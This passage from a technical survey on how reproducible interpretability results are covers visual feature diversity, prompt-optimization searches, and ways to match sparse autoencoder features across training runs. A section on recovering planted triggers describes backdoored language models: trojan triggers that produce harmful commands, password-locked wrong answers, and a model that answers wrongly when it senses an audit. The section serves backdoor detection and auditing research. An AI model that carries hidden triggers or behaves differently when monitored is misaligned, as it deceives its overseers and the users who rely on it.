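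A real facet should also survive reasonable changes to the number of clusters, k, or the diversity weight. This needs some judgement, because two real facets may merge when k is small and one may split when k is large. For the complex cell, there is no correct number of pictures. Six evenly spaced pictures are 60 degrees apart in phase and eight are 45 degrees apart, so most of the individual phases change. Both sets still cover the whole range of phases, and that range is the stable result.

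Methods that explain language-model neurons in words have the same difficulty. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups the texts that strongly activate a neuron into k clusters, with k fixed in advance. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) doesn't fix the number of clusters, but it merges clusters up to a distance of 0.5, and that threshold is also a choice. *NeuronScope* (2026) at least revises its explanations using the neuron's measured activations.

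A statistical test can help only if its baseline is sound. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, take the 50 image patches that activate a channel most, sort them into two to five clusters, and score how well separated the clusters are. As a baseline, they rotate all the points representing the patches together and score them again. Rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, so the rotated points are clustered exactly as well as the originals. A better baseline would use points drawn from a single cloud with the same overall spread.

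Gupta and Kumar's index also uses class labels and text descriptions, which have different baselines. To support the index, they replaced the part of an image that activated the channel most with a patch matching one of the channel's clusters. Activation rose more than with random or mismatched patches. This shows that the patches affect the channel, though not that the clusters are separate facets, since patches from a single broad facet should have the same effect.

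The most direct evidence of separate facets is that they have separate causes inside the network. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* takes a step toward such evidence by multiplying a neuron's inputs by the neuron's weights before clustering, which groups texts together if the same inputs drive the neuron. Gupta and Kumar describe a method called PURE, which looks for the different circuits in earlier layers that lead to a neuron's different responses. A researcher can then switch off one set of inputs and see which responses disappear.

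Suppose that a diversity search on one channel returns a cat's face, the front of a car, and eyes scattered over fur. The figures in this table are invented to show how the tests might turn out:

| Test | Cat's face | Front of a car | Scattered eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at ordinary contrast, relative to the best picture | 100% | 90% | 88% |
| Matches among the 200 new photographs that activate the channel most | 120 | 75 | 0 |
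| Diversity weight halved | Still appears | Still appears | Disappears |
| Inputs whose removal lowers the activation | Fur and ear detectors | Wheel and windscreen detectors | Fur detectors, but not eye detectors |

The picture of scattered eyes activates the channel almost as strongly as the picture of the car because it has fur between the eyes. The diversity term added the eyes to make this picture different from the first. The car looks just as out of place beside the cat, but photographs of cars also activate the channel, and they do so through different causes. If the new photographs had included no cars, the second test would have rejected the car facet even though it is real, which is a reason not to rely on any one of these tests.

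### Varied pictures shown to living neurons

In an artificial network, the search already measures the unit's activation, so showing the unit an optimized picture again adds nothing. With a living neuron, the search has to use a network that predicts the neuron's responses. Showing the pictures to the animal then tests whether the search found something true of the neuron or only of the predictive network.

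Ding, Tran and colleagues ran this test on mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,100 natural images and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Overnight, they trained four networks from different initial weights and averaged their predictions. They used this average to find the most exciting image for each neuron, and then 20 varied images that should also excite it. On a later day, they showed these images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons again.

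The search for the varied images starts from 20 copies of the most exciting image, each with different noise added, and minimizes

L = (1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image xᵢ, r* is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and d is the distance between two images in pixels. An image whose predicted response reaches 85% of r* adds nothing to the first term. Once all 20 images reach that level, only pushing the two most similar images apart improves the objective. For each neuron, Ding and colleagues kept the results from the largest λ that left every image's predicted response above 85% of r*.

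In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image, somewhat less than the network had predicted. As a control, Ding and colleagues made images that differed from the most exciting image in random ways but were closer to it than any of the varied images. These produced only 55% as much response as the varied images, and natural images chosen to be equally close produced 63% as much. The neurons therefore tolerate particular kinds of change, not just any small change.

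For many neurons, one part of the region that the neuron responds to contained the same pattern in all 20 images, while the other part contained different pieces of one texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance and tested it by building new images. Images with a fixed part and a textured part produced 86% as much response as the original varied images, but images made entirely of texture produced only 31%. Because the two-part description could have failed this test, the result is stronger evidence for it than the similarity of the 20 images alone.

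They also repeated the search starting from noise, with retrained networks, with another measure of distance and with a different search method. A neuron's new images were more similar to its original ones than another neuron's images were. This is weaker evidence than getting the same images again, but it suggests that the variety doesn't depend on one seed or one definition of difference.

Ding and colleagues found some further support in natural images. They searched 41 million photograph patches for ones that should excite a neuron as much as the varied images do. The matches looked similar to the varied images, but only 0.006% of patches qualified, which would be about three per neuron in a collection of 50,000. An artificial unit may be less selective, but a facet's absence from a modest set of photographs is weak evidence against that facet.

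Ding and colleagues picked the 500 neurons from those with unusually varied images, so the sample was not typical. A further test on neurons chosen at random from those that responded reliably and that the network predicted well gave similar results. But the recordings can confirm only the images that the search produced. If the networks failed to learn one of a neuron's facets from the first day's photographs, the search would have been unlikely to produce an image of it.

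## Restarting the search for a prompt

Restarting a prompt search usually produces a different string, often with a very different score, whereas restarted image searches often end in similar pictures. This is mainly because the program can only swap whole tokens in a prompt, so it can't move towards a better one in small steps.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient at position i gives the direction in which that embedding should move to raise the unit's activation f fastest. Every token v in the vocabulary has an embedding e(v), so the program can estimate the gain from putting v in place of the current token tᵢ:

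estimated gain = (e(v) − e(tᵢ)) · ∂f/∂e(tᵢ)

This estimate is reliable only for small moves, and a swap is usually a large one. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that many later searches build on, therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model to test a random selection of those swaps and keeps the best resulting prompt.

### One step and two endings

Suppose that a neuron responds to prompts of two tokens, with three tokens allowed in each position. These activations are invented:

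| First token | Second token "example" | Second token "is" | Second token "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "for" | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "that" | 3.0 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| "the" | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A search starts at "the dog", with an activation of 0.5. The estimated gains are +1.5 for changing "dog" to "is", +1.2 for changing it to "example", and close to zero for changing "the". The program shortlists "is" and "example" and runs the model on both prompts. The activation is only 0.9 for "the is" but 4.0 for "the example", so the program keeps "the example" even though the gradient ranked it second. The next step finds "for example", with an activation of 8.0. No single swap improves on that, so the search stops.

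Another search starts at "that dog". The best swap changes this to "that is", which has an activation of 7.8, and the search gets stuck there too. The program would have to change both tokens to reach "for example", and either change alone lowers the activation to 3.0 or less. The two searches end with nearly equal scores and no token in common.

The ending also depends on which words the search happens to test, so the same starting prompt can lead to either one. If the search from "the dog" had tested "is" but not "example", it would have moved to "the is" and then to "that is".

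Cardoso and colleagues measured both problems on SAE features. They went back to prompts that GCG had passed through and tested new swaps from the 1,024 with the best estimates. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranking, although the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. They then chose 50 features, most of them difficult, and ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts. The median gap between the highest and lowest final activation for runs from the same start was 0.20, where 1 is the feature's highest activation on a large collection of ordinary text. A starting prompt written by a language model beat one made of random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

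### Four kinds of agreement

Whether the prompts "for example" and "that is" agree depends on what a researcher compares. Both searches succeed if an activation of 7 counts as success, but the two prompts have no tokens in common.

| Agreement in | How to check it | "for example" and "that is" |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Share of runs whose prompt reaches a set activation or produces a set output | 2 of 2 |
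| Tokens | Number of tokens in both prompts, divided by the number in either | 0 of 4 |
| Meaning | Raters judge whether one description fits both prompts | Close, since both introduce an explanation |
| Effect inside the model | Compare the activations of other units, and the earlier units that cause the response | Unknown without looking inside |

Each kind supports a different claim. Success is enough to show that some text can activate the neuron. A researcher would need prompts that share the token "example" to claim that the neuron detects that word, and prompts that share a meaning to claim that it detects clarifications in general. Even if the prompts share a meaning, the model might detect "for example" and "that is" through separate mechanisms that feed the same neuron.

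Prompts that succeed in the same way can also differ in meaning. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the search had to rewrite one sentence of a story so that the model would describe a politician's healthcare plan as "rash" rather than "sound". A person would probably make the politician careless. The search produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles and a fever, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense.

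### Searches that explain or audit models

An early use of prompt search was to find out what language models know. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) ran a gradient-guided search on models trained to fill in missing words. The models gave more accurate factual answers with the resulting prompts than with prompts people had written. If one prompt draws out the knowledge, it hardly matters that another run would have found different words. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because another start might have succeeded.

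Auditors look for behaviour that a model's developers would not want. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced a method called ARCA that searches for a prompt x and an output o together. It maximizes

φ(x, o) + λ log P(o | x)

Here φ is high for the behaviour the auditor is looking for, such as an insulting reply to a polite question, and P(o | x) is the probability that the model gives output o to prompt x. ARCA fills both x and o with random tokens, then changes one position at a time. It stops at the first pair for which the model produces o and φ is above a threshold. Different starts may well return different pairs, and this variety is useful to an auditor because each pair is a genuine finding.

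Explaining a unit is more demanding, because people read the words of the prompt as a description of what the unit detects. Thompson and colleagues therefore reward fluent text as well as high activation:

L(t) = f(t) − λH(t)

H(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. Twelve tokens of ordinary text average about 3.7. The program keeps eight prompts at once, each with its own weight λ, so one run gives a range from readable prompts to garbled ones. A fairly readable prompt with a cross-entropy of 4.4 produced an activation of 2.6 in an early-layer neuron. The strongest prompt produced an activation of 6.7 but had a cross-entropy of 12.0 and made no sense. Two runs are therefore comparable only at similar levels of fluency.

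For the Pythia-12B neuron that responds to "for example", Thompson and colleagues ran the search from 60 seeds. The highest activation in each run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation per run ranged from 0 to 8.6. Prompts that activated the neuron above 5 almost always contained a phrase related to examples, but many unrelated prompts produced lower activations. A run that ends at 2.4 has evidently failed, and its prompt would explain the neuron poorly, but a researcher who used only one seed could not tell. Thompson and colleagues ran only one search for each of six other neurons, so the stability of those results is unknown.

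The best prompts for the "for example" neuron are similar mostly in meaning. The top two, with activations of 10.16 and 10.13, share only the word "example". Another pair, with activations of 7.3 and 7.6, shares no words. One prompt ends in "so for example" and the other in "ejemplo", Spanish for "example". It is less clear whether the prompts activate the neuron in the same way. Some of the strongest combine several phrases, such as "i.e." and "example", which suggests to Thompson and colleagues that the neuron responds to each phrase separately. They would like a search for prompts that activate a unit through different mechanisms.

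Independent answers are easy to overcount in such experiments. Every 30 steps, Thompson and colleagues' program keeps one of its eight prompts and discards the rest. They call this a restart, but the new prompts all derive from the one it kept. Cardoso and colleagues add that the eight prompts tend to become small variations on one string. Their program, ADAPT, keeps three groups of prompts separate so that a run can return several unrelated examples.

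Cardoso and colleagues also doubt that fluency helps much. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations, and three raters found the resulting prompts no clearer. Without the penalty, prompts with higher activations were usually easier to interpret (correlation 0.65), and those that activated the feature more strongly than any example from ordinary text were nearly always clear. This suggests that, for SAE features, low activation is a good sign that the search failed. But the raters could see a description of each feature and examples of text that activates it, which a researcher studying an unknown feature would not have.

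The choice of score can reverse a comparison of methods. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activation and found that the best of six GCG prompts beat the method of Thompson and colleagues on 63% of features. Graham and colleagues considered only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which excluded most of GCG's prompts as too garbled, and GCG lost on 92% of the features compared.

Graham and colleagues tried to free searches from dead ends like "that is" by changing several tokens at once. In one version, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 steps. In another, a second language model keeps the tokens that matter most and fills in the rest. Both versions beat the original method on more than half of the features, although searches still often got stuck. Some of the prompts showed that earlier explanations needed correcting. For one feature, examples from ordinary text pointed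 to recent celebrities, but the searches found prompts with higher activations that named famous people from the past.

### Reading meaning into the words

If a search returns a string that works, it is tempting to treat its words as the explanation. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, show how far this can mislead. They took an ordinary prompt p*, collected 100 of the model's replies to it, and searched for another prompt p that made those replies as likely as possible. They compared the two prompts by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

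d(p*, p) = average of [log P(r | p*) − log P(r | p)] over replies r to p*

The divergence is zero if the two prompts give every reply the same probability. One of the original prompts was "Name two ways to aerate soil." From the replies, GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which has a divergence of 19.4. The search produced a garbled string with a divergence of only 3.7, so the string matched the original's effect on the model more closely than GPT-4's sensible paraphrase did.

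Part of the string is meaningful. It contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess has neither "two" nor "ways", so the search must have recovered those from the replies. The odd tokens matter too. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown token, the model's replies generally changed more for the optimized prompts than for the ordinary ones.

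The role of word order is just as hard to interpret. When Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens in prompts for Pythia models, the shuffling nearly always degraded optimized prompts less than ordinary ones. For a Mistral model, it usually degraded the optimized prompts more. For Vicuna, the model used in the main experiment, there was no clear difference between the two kinds of prompt. A researcher therefore can't assume that the model processes an optimized prompt as a sentence.

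The starting point strongly affected these searches. Across 100 prompts, searches that began from GPT-4's guess found a closer match than searches from arbitrary tokens 90% of the time. Since both minimized the same quantity, most of the searches from arbitrary tokens must have missed a better answer. But when a search starts from GPT-4's guess, words in the final prompt may be left over from that guess.

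A model can give similar replies to two prompts while processing them differently. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work in which machine-made prompts and comparable natural text often followed different pathways through a model's layers, despite producing similar output.

Some searches avoid the problem of discrete tokens by optimizing the embeddings directly. The result is a continuous prompt, a list of vectors that need not match any token. To read it, researchers replace each vector with the nearest token. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested whether the words obtained this way mean anything. They trained continuous prompts for GPT-2 to solve five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, while pulling each prompt towards an unrelated text:

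loss = task error + γ · (distance from the unrelated text)

The experiments used 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences, and averaged accuracy over three seeds. On all but one task, the tokens nearest the prompts matched at least 94% of the chosen text, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. On the remaining task, classifying questions, they matched 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%. One prompt for rating films read as a line of computer code. Pulling the prompts towards a correct description of the task worked no better than pulling them towards irrelevant text.

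Two continuous prompts may read as the same words but do different things, because infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token, and small differences between those vectors can have large effects after passing through a deep network. Prompts that do the same thing may also read as any text at all. Khashabi and colleagues note that different random starts lead to different continuous prompts, but they used their three seeds to average accuracy, not to compare the prompts.

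The prompts in the two studies are hard to interpret for different reasons. The words in a garbled token prompt are the model's actual input, so each can affect the result even if a person can't say how. The words read off a continuous prompt were never the input, but a researcher can at least test them by giving them to the model as ordinary text and checking whether they still work.

### Recovering planted triggers

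In all of these cases, nobody knows the right answer in advance, but backdoors provide one. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a particular text, called the trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, had a language model track in which the organizers knew every trigger because they had planted them.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which Pythia models had been trained to produce 100 malicious outputs, each in response to ten different triggers. For example, the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." triggered a harmful computer command. Competitors received the model, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Their submissions received two scores. Output success measures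 how closely the model's response to a submitted prompt matches the intended output. Trigger recall is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the most similar prompt that the team submitted for that output. Both scores use BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases, and run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Output success | Trigger recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ, supplied as a baseline | 0.052 | 0.105 |
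| GBDA, supplied as a baseline | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT, supplied as a baseline | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, public version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | Not reported | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winning team's prompts produced nearly every malicious output but shared no more tokens with the planted triggers than random sentences did. This is the same pattern as in the toy example, on a large scale. Maloyan and colleagues report one pair of scores per method and no spread across seeds. A later account of the same results, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), labels the 0.167 as the best run's score, so a typical run may have been even closer to chance.

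More restarts would probably not have helped. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, started GCG at the planted triggers themselves. It stayed at only about 33% of them in the smaller of the competition's final models, and at 5.5% in the practice version of that model. From the rest, it moved to strings that made the malicious output more likely. A search that leaves the right answer when started there is unlikely to find it from random tokens. This happens because the objective rewards any string that produces the output, whether or not it is the one the organizers chose. Several teams tried changing the objective, but this did not solve the problem.

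The winning team's successes were not all independent either. Straznickas and colleagues found that a known trigger for one output was a very good starting point for finding a prompt for an unrelated output, sometimes in one to three steps. According to Maloyan and colleagues, one program then added each successful prompt to a pool of starting points for later searches and discarded prompts too similar to others for the same output. The number of distinct prompts in such a collection depends partly on the similarity threshold and is not a count of separate mechanisms in the model.

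Even very short triggers are hard to recover. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contained a password. The method of Thompson and colleagues recovered the one-token password "flower" in 5.1% of its prompts, and GCG did so in 2.5%. Neither recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Graham and colleagues suggest that the model's behaviour gives no signal until the whole password is present, so a search that changes one token at a time has nothing to guide it. If every prompt were an independent attempt, a 5.1% success rate would mean that about 58 attempts were needed for a 95% chance of finding "flower". Prompts from the same run resemble each other, so the real number is probably higher.

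A better search objective can make a large difference. Another of Graham and colleagues' models gave wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. Searching for prompts that caused wrong answers never led to a recognizable trigger. They then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger from the model's activations, and searched for prompts that activated the probe. The new prompts came much closer to the intended trigger and caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor would rarely have.

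An auditor may be able to detect a backdoor without finding its exact trigger, because it can be enough to find some string that works suspiciously well. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a research programme that ran many rounds of backdoor detection, warns that this kind of search can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same output, as they did in the programme's challenge. Yet in a 2024 round on language models, methods from two teams ranked every model with a backdoor above every clean one.

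## Comparing two learned dictionaries

Researchers who restart an image or prompt search can compare the new result directly with the old one. Retraining an SAE produces thousands of new features in no particular order, so researchers have to match features between the two runs before they can say whether the runs agree. They can compare the features' directions, the inputs on which the features fire, or the subspaces that groups of features span. These comparisons can give quite different answers for the same pair of SAEs.

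### Order and scale

A feature's position in the dictionary is arbitrary, as the shuffled SAE illustrates. In a ReLU SAE, the scale of each feature is arbitrary too. Write wᵢ for row i of the encoder matrix W, bᵢ for its offset and dᵢ for column i of D. For any positive number s,

max(0, s(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)) · (dᵢ/s) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ) · dᵢ

If s is 2, the feature's coefficient doubles and its direction vector halves in length, so its contribution stays the same. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction can still change, because the doubled coefficient may push another feature out of the k largest. Paulo and Belrose note that the standard training recipe prevents this rescaling by fixing the length of every column of D at 1.

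A sound comparison should give a perfect score to two SAEs that differ only in the order and scale of their features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) checks this by reordering and rescaling the features of a trained SAE and requiring the matching program to recover the original order.

### Comparing directions

Cosine similarity ignores length, so it takes care of scale. To take care of order, researchers compute the similarity Sᵢⱼ = cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) between every feature i of one SAE and every feature j of the other, then look for good pairs. Suppose that SAEs A and B have three features each, with these invented similarities:

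| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The simplest measure is mean maximum cosine similarity. It takes each feature's best score in the other dictionary and averages these scores over all n features:

MMCS(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) traces this measure to a 2022 paper that compared a learned dictionary with a known true one. In the example, the best scores are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.883. All three exceed 0.7, a common threshold for a match. But A1 and A2 both have B1 as their best partner, which the formula allows.

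*Group-SAE* (2024) points out that the result also depends on which dictionary comes first. From B to A, the best scores are 0.95, 0.3 and 0.8, which average 0.683 because B2 has no close match in A. Some researchers report the average of the two directions, which is 0.783 here.

One-to-one matching gives every feature its own partner. It looks for the pairing π with the highest total similarity:

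π* = argmax Σᵢ Sᵢ,π₍ᵢ₎

Three features can be paired in only six ways. The best pairing matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.05 and an average of 0.683. Two of these matches are above 0.7. Matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead lowers the total to 1.9. For large dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one, though its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching two dictionaries of 65,536 features took a few hours.

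The example contains three matches if the question is whether every feature in A has a similar feature in B. It contains only two if the question is whether A and B contain the same list of features, because each feature can then be matched only once, which leaves A2 and B2 unmatched. A1 and A2 are both so close to B1 that the cosine similarity between A1 and A2 must be at least 0.72, so dictionary A has two similar features where B has one.

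Song and colleagues turn one-to-one matching into a score for whole dictionaries, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max over π of Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′π₍ᵢ₎)|

With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs. The example again gives 0.683. Three mediocre feature pairs could give the same average, so we can learn little from it about any one feature. Song and colleagues take the absolute value because they count two directions as equivalent if they differ only in sign. That makes sense if coefficients can be negative. In an SAE whose coefficients are never negative, a feature that adds d and one that adds −d push activations in opposite directions, yet PW-MCC would score them as a perfect match.

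Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They compute one matching from the decoder columns and another from the encoder rows, and count features i and j as shared only if

π_dec(i) = π_enc(i) = j, cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7 and cos(wᵢ, w′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7

The decoder column determines what a feature adds to the reconstruction, and the encoder row helps determine when it fires. Suppose the encoder matching in the example gives the same three pairs, with similarities of 0.85, 0.4 and 0.6. Then only A1 and B1 are shared, because the encoder similarity between A3 and B3 is too low. In one pair of SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained, the average similarity was 0.72 where the two matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed, so disagreement usually indicates a poor match.

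These measures score a pair of dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues instead score each feature by its reappearance probability, the chance that another run contains a feature similar to it:

pᵢ = Pr(maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) ≥ 0.7)

They estimate pᵢ as the share of other runs in which this happens. Their main experiment has 96 SAEs, so they compare each feature against 95 other runs. They call a feature stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (4 or fewer). Categories this extreme need many runs, because with only four comparisons, a feature whose true probability is 0.5 would reappear in all four about 6% of the time.

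| Measure | Result in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine similarity | 0.883 from A to B, 0.683 from B to A | Whether features share a partner, and when they fire |
| One-to-one matching and PW-MCC | 0.683, with two matches | Features that correspond to several others, and when features fire |
| Strict shared-feature rule | One shared feature | How close the near misses were, and most of what decides firing apart from the encoder row |
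| Reappearance probability | All three features of A reappear in B | Whether features share a partner, when they fire, and how far they are above or below 0.7 |

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and how strict that threshold is depends on the dimension of the space. In the earlier example of four features on a plane, turning the set by 45 degrees misaligns it as much as possible, yet every feature would still count as reappearing. The threshold is far stricter in the high-dimensional spaces that SAEs work in. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) calculate in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* that two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, although the best of thousands of random candidates will score higher.

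### How much the choice of measure matters

Allowing features to share a partner makes little difference in at least some SAEs trained on language models. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared features was essentially unchanged when they used nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one matching. One-to-one matching had already paired most features with their nearest neighbour, and the exceptions, like A2, had a nearest neighbour with another partner. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched by either method were matched by both. They prefer nearest neighbours because that method takes much less computation and gives each feature its own score.

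The threshold matters more. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share of stable features fell and the share of unstable ones rose for every type of SAE they tried. The ranking of the types stayed the same, so comparing two types is safer than stating that a certain percentage of features is stable.

The largest differences appear when a rule also considers the encoder. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 1,568 features on images of handwritten digits, using three seeds. In one version, 48.3% of features had a decoder similarity above 0.7 to some feature in another run, but only 1.7% were shared under the strict rule. That rule also requires unique partners, and the percentages don't show which requirement excluded more features. The encoder requirement seems likelier to have done so, since requiring unique partners made little difference in the language-model SAEs.

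The choice of measure can change which of two methods looks better. Two of the versions Jedryszek and Crook tested had the same penalty on large weights but initialized and constrained the decoder differently. The first had a higher mean maximum similarity (0.51 against 0.39), but the second had far more features above 0.7 (43% against 7%). Most features in the first version were moderately similar to a feature in the other run, while in the second a large group matched well and the rest hardly matched at all.

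The percentage of shared features also depends on which features are counted. With the squared (L2) penalty, many features collapsed during training. Of all features, 12.5% were shared under the strict rule, compared with 14.1% for an otherwise similar version with an L1 penalty on the weights. Excluding collapsed features raised the L2 figure to 22.5% and barely changed the L1 figure.

### Comparing activations

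Researchers can compare directions from the weights alone, without running the network on any text. But as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains, a high decoder cosine means only that two features write in similar directions, not that they are active on the same tokens. To check that, researchers run both SAEs on the same inputs and compare the coefficients. If hᵢ(x) and h′ⱼ(x) are the coefficients of two features on input x, and E is the average over inputs, their activation similarity is

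ρ(i, j) = E[hᵢh′ⱼ] / √(E[hᵢ²] E[h′ⱼ²])

Two features can be compared by the cosine between their lists of coefficients over the same inputs. Correlation subtracts each feature's average first, which changes the result little for features that fire rarely but can matter for those that fire often. A simpler measure, firing overlap, ignores the size of the coefficients. It divides the number of inputs on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does.

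Suppose one feature has coefficients 4, 2 and 0 on three inputs and another has 4, 0 and 1. Their activation similarity is 16/√(20 × 17), or about 0.87, because both have their largest coefficient on the first input. Their firing overlap is only 1/3, because only one of the three inputs activates both. Activation similarity suits questions about strong responses, and firing overlap those about the full range of inputs a feature covers.

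Agreement in direction and agreement in activation are independent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a simple construction in which every activation is a positive multiple z of one direction g. One feature has direction g and fires with coefficient z only when z is at most 2. The other has the same direction and coefficient but fires only when z is above 2. Together they reconstruct every activation perfectly. The cosine between their directions is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire together. If two SAEs both contain this pair of features, all four cosines between one SAE's features and the other's are 1, so matching by direction is as likely to pair the wrong features as the right ones.

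Conversely, two features can always fire together with equal strength even though their directions have a cosine of 0. This happens if every activation is z(g₁ + g₂), with g₁ and g₂ at right angles, and one feature adds zg₁ while the other adds zg₂.

The same thing can happen in an ordinary ReLU SAE because the encoder and decoder have separate weights. Suppose words for cats produce the activation g + u and words for dogs produce g − u, where u is at right angles to g. A feature with encoder row u fires only on cats, and one with encoder row −u fires only on dogs, even if both have g as their decoder direction. The strict rule would reject this pair because the encoder rows point in opposite directions. Li creates such mismatches deliberately by moving a trained SAE's encoder rows and offsets to other features without changing the decoder. Every decoder cosine between the original and the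 copy is still 1, but the coefficients now belong to different features.

Similar encoder rows don't guarantee that two features fire on the same inputs either. The offset bᵢ affects how easily a feature fires, and in a TopK SAE its activation must also be among the k largest. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a feature that almost never makes it into the top k.

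Li combines direction and activation by comparing what two features add to the reconstruction, hᵢdᵢ and h′ⱼd′ⱼ. He divides the squared distance between these contributions, summed over all inputs, by the squared size of the first. If both directions have length 1, expanding the square gives

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the directions, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the overall size of the second feature's coefficients relative to the first's. The error is zero only if all three equal 1. A pair with c = 0.9, ρ = 0.8 and r = 1 has an error of 0.56, more than twice Li's limit of 0.25, even though each value looks good on its own. Even when the error is small, removing one feature may affect the network's output differently from removing the other.

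One-to-one matching works badly when one SAE has a broad feature that the other splits into several narrower ones. Suvorikova and colleagues consider a simple case in which the narrower features all have the broad feature's direction but never fire together. The activation similarity between the broad feature and a narrower one is √m, where m is the narrower feature's share of the broad feature's total squared coefficient. If the narrower features have equal shares, this similarity is 0.71 when there are two of them and 0.32 when there are ten. One-to-one matching would match one narrower feature and leave the others unmatched, although together they do exactly what the broad feature does.

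Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use optimal transport, which lets a feature divide its weight among several partners. Each feature's weight is its average squared coefficient as a share of the dictionary's total. Each unit of weight sent from feature i to feature j adds 2(1 − ρ(i, j)) to the objective, and the optimal plan minimizes the total while sending out all of A's weight and filling all of B's. A small extra penalty spreads the plan out and makes it unique. With equal weights and no penalty, the optimal plan is a one-to-one matching.

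When the method was applied to SAEs trained on a very small language model that writes children's stories, two features from different seeds both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but that weight made up only 54.76% of the second feature's total. The first feature therefore corresponds to about half of the second, which a yes-or-no match can't express.

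Any measure based on activations depends on the inputs. The same five SAEs differed from one another slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals, with average scores of 1.054 and 1.028 on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference is small but well outside the sampling error for those SAEs. Directions don't change with the text, so a measure based on them alone would have given the same score for both topics.

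According to *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, longer training brings decoder directions closer together across seeds, while agreement in activations lags behind. A researcher who checks only directions might therefore stop training too early.

### Comparing subspaces

Two groups of features can span the same subspace even if no feature in one group closely matches a feature in the other. The subspace a group spans is the set of all weighted sums of its directions. In the plane example, the original four features and the turned ones both span the whole plane, so the two groups match perfectly when compared by subspace.

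To measure this, Gerasimov and colleagues put the directions of a group of features from run s into the columns of a matrix Xₛ. From the corresponding group in run a, they find the r perpendicular directions that capture most of that group, using singular value decomposition. If Pₐ is the projection onto those r directions, the score is

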